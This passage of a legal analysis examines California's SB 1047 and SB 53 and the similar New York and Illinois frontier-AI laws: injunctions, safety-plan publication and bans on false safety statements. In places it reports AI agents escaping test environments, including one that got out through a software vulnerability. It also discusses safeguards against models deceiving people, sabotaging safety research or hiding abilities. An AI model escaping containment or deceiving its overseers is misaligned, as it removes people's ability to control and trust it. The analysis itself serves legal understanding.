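The Appropriations Committee approved amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave some of its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day.

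The enforcement clause changed as follows:

| | 8 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to sue | Attorney General must sue on reasonable cause to believe there is a violation | Attorney General may sue after finding a violation | Attorney General may sue for a violation |
| Condition for an injunction | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or an imminent risk or threat | A violation; no harm or imminent risk needed |
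| Condition for the main fine on developers | A violation | A violation from 2026 onwards | A violation from 2026 onwards that causes death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or is an imminent risk or threat |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of development cost, excluding labour; 30 percent for later violations | 10 percent of the cost of training compute; 30 percent for later violations | Same as in June |
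| Shutdown and deletion | Both named | Both named, with limits on their use for violations before 2026 | Neither named, but the court may grant "any other relief" it considers appropriate |

Removing the words "shutdown" and "deletion" probably changed less than it seems to. A judge could still have ordered either under the general words at the end of the clause, though a developer would have pointed out that lawmakers had struck the specific ones. The safety plan could also have led to a court-ordered shutdown. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) explains that the plan had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The developer also had to follow the plan as written. If the conditions arose and the developer did not shut down, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to enforce the plan.

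The enrolled text was milder than Anthropic's proposal toward a developer that published no safety plan. Anthropic's proposal did not rule out a fine for this. Under the enrolled text, the main fine applied only if the omission caused harm or was itself an imminent threat, and a missing document is rarely an imminent threat. A court would ordinarily have ordered the developer to publish a plan and pay the state's legal costs, and could have held it in contempt if it disobeyed.

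### Whether the Attorney General had to wait for harm

Some commentators wrote that the amended bill let the Attorney General sue only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Nathan Calvin described the amendments differently in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that they limited civil penalties to those cases and simplified the rules on injunctions.

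The enrolled text supports Calvin. Section 22606 allows the Attorney General to sue "for a violation of this chapter" and then lists what the state can recover in separate numbered paragraphs. The words about harm and imminent risk are in the first paragraph, which covers the main fine. The fourth paragraph covers injunctions and reads in full "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no condition attached.

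The third paragraph also sets fines, starting at up to $50,000, for auditors and operators of large computing clusters. These fines don't require harm either, and they would make little sense if the state couldn't sue until somebody was hurt. The April and June versions did attach a harm condition to injunctions, but lawmakers took it out, which suggests they didn't intend injunctions to require harm. The mistaken reading may come from people who remembered the old condition and heard that the August version had added a new one.

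Other readers at the time reached the same conclusion. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists injunctions separately from the fines that require harm. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer that fails to take reasonable care without causing harm faces only an injunction. He was wrong, however, that a fine required the violation to cause or enable a critical harm, because one injury or some damaged property was enough under the enrolled text.

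Section 22606 expressly authorised injunctions, so the Attorney General could have relied on the presumption of public harm from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, and would have had an easy case against a developer with no published plan. In his overview, Calvin reassured readers that the bar would be high because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, but he was describing the ordinary rule.

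In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Attorney General could still enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) called this power much narrower than the earlier one but "still a vector for overreach". It also worried about compulsory yearly audits, because auditors would have to decide, under binding rules from a state agency, whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The company still judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

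### The argument for acting before harm

The case for enforcement before harm occurs starts from the limits of liability. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would save the public far more than it cost, but a company that cared only about money would skip it.

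The state could make liability work better by requiring insurance, so that the developer pays for the risk in its premiums. Anthropic's August letter mentions insurance regulation as one possibility, but Anthropic has since told investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to the nonprofits' complaint. Courts could instead impose punitive damages for smaller accidents, which the enrolled text allowed. California requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, so a developer that was only careless would not owe them. They would also help only if a smaller accident happened before the catastrophe.

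Supporters add that a catastrophe can't be undone. A single death can't be undone either, and the law doesn't require a judge's permission for every activity that might kill someone. A catastrophe differs in its scale and in leaving no second chance to learn from the mistake. Developers can reply that some court orders, such as one to delete a model, are also irreversible. This is a good argument against deletion but a weak one against a pause, which a judge can lift when there is better evidence.

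The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm, because policymaking is slow and AI models spread quickly. Opponents of pre-harm enforcement can accept most of this, since a legislature can pass a liability law early, so that developers know what they will owe, and still leave enforcement until after an accident. That reply is persuasive for harms that build up slowly, but it fails when a model's weights have been stolen or released, because no later order can bring back the copies.

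Pre-harm enforcement depends on officials and judges being able to recognise a dangerous developer in time. If they can't, it will stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. The limits of liability don't make those errors any less likely.

### The argument against it

Anthropic disputed that assumption in its July letter. It argued that even the best practices in AI safety were still a matter of research, so the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Its best evidence was its experience with its own voluntary safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the plan, and applying it to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic had an interest in lighter rules, but a company seldom gains by admitting that its own safety plan was unclear.

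Waiting until after a catastrophe wouldn't remove the difficulty. A judge or jury would still have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and Anthropic's proposal would have had them compare the developer's plan with best practices. They would know by then which safeguard had failed, but only because the catastrophe had happened. The objection is strong against a suit over reasonable care but weak against one over an unpublished plan or lies about a plan, because a court can establish either of those without settling any science.

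A related worry is that rules would be fixed too early. Anthropic called safety plans "wet clay" and warned that detailed requirements might lock the industry into poor practices. The enrolled text partly addressed this by letting developers write and change their own plans, and by requiring them to consider official guidance but not to follow it. Still, a developer facing a yearly audit and a possible injunction would have a reason to copy whatever passed the previous year, even if its engineers had since thought of something better.

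In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase exaggerates how prescriptive the enrolled text was, since it required a shutdown capability and cybersecurity protections but left the engineering to the developer. The phrase better describes the versions from before August.

The worry about early rules also applies only for a limited time. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. Two years had passed by the time California sued OpenAI. It's unclear whether best practices are better established, since a leading developer had just failed to keep its agents inside a test environment. That failure could mean that the science is still too unsettled for rules, or that developers can't be left to settle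 it alone.

Anthropic also thought that liability would appeal to people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could decline to take precautions "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of its case, because a catastrophe would endanger everyone else too, and developers that doubt the danger are least likely to respond to a threat of liability for it.

### The reasons for the veto

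Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mostly to its choice of which models to cover. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, so it would impose strict rules on a very large model doing routine work but none on a small one making critical decisions.

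Newsom did not object to the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but left out the express power to seek injunctions.

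## Failure to publish a safety plan

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 without the injunction clause that SB 1047 had contained, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws modelled on SB 53. All three states require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, but none of the three laws expressly lets a judge order a developer to do so. A prosecutor who wants such an order has to rely on an older, more general statute, and no court has yet decided whether such a statute allows one.

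### What developers must publish, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety plan on its website. The duty applies to any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company can therefore break the law before it releases the model. It must also review the plan at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

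SB 53 also requires a transparency report, and this duty does depend on a model's release. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually release with a model.

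"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that uses a model only in-house therefore does not have to publish a report on it, however capable the model is. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

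The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires the same two documents from 1 January 2027 for models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a safety plan until 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no later date for transparency reports, so it appears to require those from 2027.

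Most of the companies these laws cover already publish a plan. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, written to fit all three states' laws, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Prosecutors are more likely to find a newcomer without a plan. The firm also cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though some of their developers will earn too little to be required to publish a safety plan.

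### What counts as a compliant plan

A large developer in California owes a penalty if it fails to publish "a compliant document", a term that SB 53 doesn't define. The plan must at least cover ten listed topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight.

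A plan that covers all ten topics badly is a harder case. SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard for the approach. Suppose a plan's only sentence on outside assessment is "We consider using third parties where appropriate." A prosecutor could argue that one vague sentence doesn't meet the statute's definition of a safety plan as "documented technical and organizational protocols". The developer would reply that lawmakers deliberately left the contents to the company. That reply has some force because SB 53's stated aim is transparency, and the sentence accurately shows readers that the company hasn't committed to outside assessment.

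New York's attorney general would have a better case against the same sentence, because the New York act requires the plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. The words "in detail" must add something to the requirement, even though the two states' lists of topics are the same and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls their plans identical.

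In all three states a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the full plan. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General has to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena, to find out whether a redaction was necessary. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor the unredacted documents.

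### The remedies in the three statutes

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
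| Private right to sue over a missing plan | None stated | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| Express power to order publication | None | None | None |
| Remedies under other laws | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Text | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

California's penalty clause, section 22757.15, doesn't specify how to count violations. If a plan is missing for 200 days, a court could find one violation or 200. A developer that expects to pay $1 million only once might choose to pay rather than publish, which is the main reason to want an injunction.

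The clause's second gap is that it applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish a basic transparency report. A company with $300 million in revenue that releases a frontier model without a report breaks SB 53 but owes no penalty under it. The same is true in New York and Illinois.

SB 53 provides for one kind of injunction. An employee who works on the risk of serious safety incidents can ask a court to stop the developer from punishing or silencing whistleblowers. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. This clause can protect an engineer who reports that the company has no safety plan, but it doesn't require the company to publish one.

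### Whether the Unfair Competition Law fills the gap

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) might fill the gap because it bans "unlawful" business practices. The California Supreme Court explained in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999) that a violation of another law can be the basis for a separate UCL claim.

Section 17203 lets a court enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the practice. The words "proposes to engage" allow a suit before a release, for example when an AI company has announced a launch date and still has no transparency report.

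California's Civil Code generally bars courts from granting an injunction to enforce a penalty, but Section 17202 lifts that rule in unfair-competition cases. Without this exception, a developer could use the rule to block an order to publish, because a penalty is the only remedy that SB 53 provides for a missing plan.

Section 17205 adds the UCL's remedies to those under other California laws "unless otherwise expressly provided", so a developer that wants to avoid an injunction has to find an express exclusion in SB 53. The best candidate is the sentence allowing "only" the Attorney General to recover the penalty, but that sentence concerns "a civil penalty described in this section", not an injunction under the UCL.

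The developer's better argument is that lawmakers didn't intend courts to enforce SB 53's publication duty by injunction. SB 1047, by the same senator, had an express injunction clause, but SB 53 has no such clause. SB 53 does include a detailed injunction procedure for whistleblowers, which suggests the omission was deliberate. California courts also recognise a rule that when a statute creates a new right and a comprehensive scheme for enforcing it, the scheme is exclusive. The state Supreme Court discussed this rule in Rojo v. Kliger (1990). The developer can invoke it because nobody had a legal duty to publish an AI safety plan before SB 53.

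The developer could also cite Loeffler v. Target (2014), in which customers sued Target under consumer-protection law, claiming it had wrongly charged sales tax on takeaway coffee. The California Supreme Court rejected the suit because the tax code had its own procedure for deciding whether a sale was taxable.

Both precedents involve much more detailed schemes than SB 53's. The tax code has an agency, a refund process and rules on who can take a dispute to court. For a missing plan, SB 53 has two short paragraphs about a fine. Lawmakers also wrote that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the UCL was existing law. A developer could read that sentence as preserving only claims over older duties, such as the duty not to deceive customers, but even that reading doesn't supply the express exclusion that section 17205 requires.

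The California Supreme Court has also allowed UCL claims based on statutes that put tighter limits on who can enforce them. In Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores (1998), it let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the UCL over cigarette sales to minors, even though the criminal law on such sales gave private parties no right to sue. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), it let customers base a UCL claim on a federal bank disclosure law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law. The court did so partly because Congress had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws.

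The Attorney General can therefore probably use the UCL to get an order to publish. The same reasoning would cover a smaller developer that must publish a transparency report but faces no penalty for failing to, although that developer could argue that lawmakers chose to exempt it from enforcement. A district attorney could try the same claim, since the UCL lets local prosecutors sue, but would have to persuade a judge that the word "only" in SB 53 applies just to SB 53's own penalty. Since 2004, the UCL has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the violation, and a failure to publish a document rarely causes such a loss.

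### What happened to New York's injunction clause

The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, did provide for injunctions. The clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, as well as "injunctive or declaratory relief".

That clause will never take effect. The amending act repeals the whole of the original Article 44-B on 1 January 2027, the day the original act takes effect, and replaces it with a new article in which section 1422 deals with incident reports and section 1427 deals with violations. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed the amending act on 27 March 2026 as Chapter 96. In the official code, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) provides for penalties of up to $1 million and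 $3 million and doesn't mention an injunction. Counsel Stack's page still shows the old clause, which could mislead readers.

It is less clear that lawmakers wanted to rule out injunctions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, then agreed with its sponsor, Alex Bores, to replace much of it. The injunction clause may have disappeared simply because California's text didn't have one.

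New York's attorney general could also use section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which allows the office to ask for an order against a business that engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or shows "persistent fraud or illegality" (text reproduced by Leagle, a database of court decisions). The statute defines persistent illegality to include continuing an illegal act, so leaving one safety plan unpublished for months could be enough. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) traces the law to 1956 and lists nursing homes and debt-relief companies among its recent targets.

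The test for an injunction under section 63(12) is also easier to meet than the ordinary one. In People v. Greenberg (2016), New York's highest court held that the Attorney General can win a permanent injunction by showing a reasonable likelihood of a continuing violation. If a developer has been told its plan is missing and still refuses to publish it, that refusal would be evidence of such a likelihood.

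A developer would answer that when lawmakers want to connect a new law to section 63(12), they do so explicitly. Under another article of the General Business Law, repeated violations count as persistent illegality, and the Attorney General may sue to enjoin them. The amended RAISE Act has no such provision, and lawmakers removed the express clause that its predecessor contained. In People v. Grasso (2008), New York's highest court also barred the Attorney General's common-law claims over an executive's pay because they did not require the proof of fault that the nonprofit statute required.

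That case is weaker support than it looks, because section 63(12) is itself a statute and covers illegality in general. The amended RAISE Act also preserves remedies under existing law. The Attorney General would probably win, but the repeal gives New York developers a better argument than California developers have, because California's lawmakers never removed an injunction clause from an enacted law.

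Illinois has no close equivalent of either statute. Its consumer-fraud law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against deceptive or unfair practices, but violating another law doesn't automatically count as such a practice. The state would have to argue that releasing a frontier model without the required documents is unfair to consumers.

### A release with no plan online

Suppose Brightwater, an invented company with $900 million in revenue in 2026, releases a frontier model in all three states on 1 March 2027. Its website has a launch post and a price list, but no safety plan or transparency report.

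Brightwater has broken two duties in California, two in New York and one in Illinois, where the plan isn't due until 2028. If each missing document is one violation, the maximum penalties are $2 million in California, $4 million in New York and $1 million in Illinois. The $7 million total is less than 0.8 percent of Brightwater's revenue.

The Attorney General can easily prove that the documents are missing, but must also show that the law applies. Brightwater is a private company, and its launch post doesn't state how much computing power it used. If it claims to have used only 8 × 10^25 operations, California would need its training records or an expert's estimate to challenge that figure. This could become the longest dispute in the case.

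Once the state has shown that the law applies, it can ask for either of two orders. An order to publish would give Brightwater, say, 14 days to post a transparency report for the model and a plan that covers the ten topics. Brightwater could keep selling the model in the meantime. An order not to deploy would take the model off the market until both documents were online.

SB 53 supports a ban on deployment more strongly when the transparency report is missing than when only the safety plan is. Brightwater had to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so deploying without it was the unlawful practice, and a judge can forbid that directly. The duty to publish a safety plan does not depend on a release, so the unlawful practice is the failure to publish, and the natural remedy is an order to publish. If only the plan were missing, Brightwater could argue that a ban on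 deployment went further than section 17203 allows, because an order to publish would be enough. That argument would no longer be persuasive if Brightwater ignored such an order.

The difference also matters on appeal, because in California an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a party to act, but usually not one that forbids an act. If ordered to publish its plan, Brightwater could therefore keep it offline for months by appealing. An order forbidding a release would normally stay in force during an appeal. But Brightwater has already released its model, and a court might treat an order to withdraw it as requiring action, so the state would have been better off suing before 1 March.

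A ban on deployment is a severe order, but Brightwater could end it by posting two documents, so the company would have difficulty claiming hardship. Being able to end the ban this way also gives Brightwater a reason to post the least detailed plan that might pass, and the parties would then argue over what "compliant" means.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This statement is separate from the safety plan. Illinois has nearly the same rule. A judge who enforced such a rule by injunction could stop training as well as release, which California's publication duties don't support. But the statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the stated penalty for not filing is $1,000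 a day plus any unpaid fees. New York's new AI office can decide what else the statement must contain and can make rules on sending safety plans to the office. If it required the plan as part of the statement, a missing plan could become a reason to stop development.

### The compelled-speech objection

A developer could also argue that the First Amendment bars the state from forcing it to publish a safety plan, because the amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates the content of speech. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

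Courts review commercial disclosure requirements more leniently under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned the terms of the lawyer's own services. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

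The U.S. Supreme Court limited that rule in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), a challenge by centres that oppose abortion. California required licensed clinics to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The court found that the notice probably violated the First Amendment, because it advertised the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. Unlicensed centres had to state that they had no licence, in as many as 13 languages, which the court found unduly burdensome. It said it did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings.

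Two later decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California threaten SB 53 more. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the social media company challenged a law requiring platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports weren't commercial speech, because they proposed no sale and made the company take positions on contested political questions, and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. In NetChoice v. Bonta, decided a few weeks earlier, the court blocked a rule that made online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. A developer would argue that SB 53 is the same kind of law, because it also makes companies write down their view of a risk and their plan for dealing with it.

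California would reply that the risk in NetChoice came from what children might read, so the state was indirectly pressing companies to censor lawful speech. SB 53 instead concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer can describe how it tests whether its models help with pathogens without taking a side on a political question. It writes the plan in its own words and may redact secrets. On this view, a safety plan resembles the accident plan that a chemical plant files with regulators.

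That reply works best for the factual parts of a plan, such as which outside laboratories test the models and who can approve a release. It works less well for the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, because experts disagree about those and a developer may sincerely believe there is no danger at all. SB 53 is severable, so a court could strike down one required topic and leave the rest. If strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest, but the state would still have to explain why developers must publish their plans. A confidential filing with the Office of Emergency Services would inform the officials who can act on a plan, and SB 53 already uses such filings for internal risks.

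xAI's challenge to Assembly Bill 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, has produced an early ruling in the state's favour. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block that law while the case continues. He reasoned that it doesn't ask a developer for its opinions about the data. The ruling helps California defend the factual parts of SB 53, but a list of data sources is much further from opinion than an account of how a company judges the risk of catastrophe.

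## False statements about a safety plan

Once a developer publishes its safety plan, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it and forbids lying about it. In some ways it is easier to get an injunction against a lie than against a failure to publish a plan, because the law of deception is much older than AI and several statutes expressly let a court stop a false claim before it hurts anybody. It is harder to use a false claim to get an order governing what the company builds as well as what it says.

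### What SB 53 forbids a developer to say

Section 22757.12(e) of the California Legislature's text bans every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its management of that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement their safety plans or whether they comply with them. The bans aren't limited to published documents, so a social media post, a sales pitch or an answer to a legislator could break the law.

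The subject matter is narrower. A lie about privacy, or about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, doesn't concern the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that SB 53 calls catastrophic. It is less clear whether a lie about an AI agent's minor escape from a test environment is covered. The company could argue that nobody was going to die, so the statement didn't concern catastrophic risk. The state could reply that the statute lists loss of control among the causes of a catastrophe, so a claim about how well a company contains its agents is a claim about how it manages that risk. That reply is stronger if the company made a general claim about containment than if it only played down one incident.

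The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI asked California in August to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation. The act's ban on false statements already covers unreleased frontier models, so when OpenAI chose to discuss the attack, anything it said about how it manages catastrophic risk had to be accurate.

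SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. A court applying SB 53 would have to decide whose view to consider in place of the investor's. The act's findings refer to giving accurate information to "the government and the public", which suggests that a statement is material if it would matter to an official deciding whether to investigate or a customer deciding whether to buy.

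Suppose a developer reports that an outside laboratory spent 120 hours testing a model, when the true figure is 110. The statement is false but probably not material. If the laboratory tested only an earlier version, not the one released, the error is material, because readers would wrongly believe that an outsider had checked the product they were using. A statement can also mislead without being false, as when a company that doesn't look for escapes says it has never detected one.

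The bans don't apply to a statement that the developer made both in good faith and reasonably in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a safety claim without checking it has acted in good faith but may not have acted reasonably. SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove the exception, but California courts usually require the party claiming an exception to prove it.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated, and that an agent got out through a software vulnerability. This kind of fact would determine whether the exception applies. Suppose another developer had told the public in June that its test environment was isolated, and an agent escaped in July. If the company's engineers had tried hard to break out before the statement and failed, the exception would probably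 protect it. If nobody had tried, the company had no good reason to believe the statement, and the exception would probably not apply.

The exception also helps the state defend against a First Amendment challenge. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to deny statements protection just because they are false. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a flat ban on false statements about the risk might punish an executive for taking the losing side in a scientific dispute. The exception protects an executive who sincerely holds a view and has a reasonable basis for it. Misleading commercial claims have no First Amendment protection, so a ban on lying to customers is much easier to defend.

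### Smaller developers, and what the speaker must know

SB 53 forbids smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers. Money from investors doesn't count towards the revenue threshold for being a large developer, so a start-up with no product could spend $2 billion from investors on the most capable model in the world, falsely claim to have ruled out that the model could help anyone make biological weapons, and owe no penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General would have to sue under the UCL instead.

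The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's act have the same gap. They also repeat California's two bans and the exception almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes a ban with a good-faith exception. None of the three states requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false.

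New York's original act banned only false or materially misleading statements that a developer made "knowingly", so the state would have had to prove what was in an executive's mind. The amended act doesn't require that proof, and it gives an express defence to a developer that acted honestly and carefully but made a mistake. Knowledge still matters in all three states, because a developer that knew its statement was false can't claim good faith.

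The Illinois act differs in its timing and in the evidence it could give prosecutors. Its ban on false statements takes effect with the rest of the act in 2027, but developers don't have to publish a plan until 2028. A large developer that already has a voluntary plan could therefore break the act in 2027 by lying about whether it follows that plan. From 2028, the yearly outside auditor must describe any material deviation from the developer's duties, which include complying with its plan. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A prosecutor could then compare the auditor's findings with what the company had told the public.

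### Breaking the plan as a separate violation

SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its plan, and the penalty clause lists failure to comply separately from false statements. To prove a breach, the state needs the plan and evidence that the developer did not follow it. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly and reasonably misreads its plan can still owe a penalty for breaking it.

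A breach can also make a statement false, depending on the timing. Suppose Calder, an invented company, publishes a plan in January with the sentence "An outside laboratory tests every model before release." In March it releases a model that no outsider has tested.

- If Calder had never used an outside laboratory, the sentence was false in January.
- If Calder had used one for every earlier model, the sentence was true in January and stopped being true in March. The state could argue that Calder kept making the claim for as long as it left the sentence online.
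- If Calder's March transparency report claims that it followed its plan, that is a new false statement, and an easier one to prove because Calder already knew that it had skipped the test.

The state could seek one penalty for skipping the test and another for the false report.

Calder might reply that its plan was a set of goals, not a description of what it did. A similar argument worked for Hewlett-Packard in 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders claimed that the published code had misled them. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't amount to a claim that everyone obeys it. But SB 53 requires a company to comply with its safety plan, so a reader has better reason than with an ethics code to believe that the company does what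 the plan describes.

A developer can avoid a breach by changing its plan first, and it has 30 days to publish a material change. Calder could drop the outside test from its plan on the day of the release and leave the old plan online for almost a month. It wouldn't be breaking its current plan, but it would be making a false statement if it told customers during that month that it followed the plan on its website.

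### The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own plan about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, at the launch, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking a precautionary approach. Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework.

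The category mattered because the plan required safeguards for models in it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. These safeguards protect against users who want to attack somebody. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

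OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It called the plan's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI read the plan as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

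The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't prove that the new one lacked that ability. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the plan didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI has a better defence against a claim that it made false statements than against a claim that it breached its safety plan. It explained in its report how it interpreted the plan, and it disclosed that its tests were only proxies, so a reader who knows both facts is hard to mislead. To defeat the claim of breach, however, OpenAI needs a court to accept its reading of the plan. No statute sets out how judges should interpret an ambiguous safety plan, but California contract law resolves some ambiguities against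 the party that wrote the text, and a prosecutor could ask for the same approach. If a developer could decide what its plan meant in each new release report, it could loosen the plan whenever a safeguard became inconvenient. OpenAI could answer that it published the clarification with the model and so hid nothing.

OpenAI put the model in the high category without definitive evidence, which may have triggered safeguards that a less careful company would have avoided by waiting for more proof. A court that enforced the plan strictly would therefore give developers a reason to delay such classifications.

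Nolan reported that the California Attorney General's office said on 10 February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An official decision could have settled how much freedom a company has to interpret its own plan.

### The Federal Trade Commission

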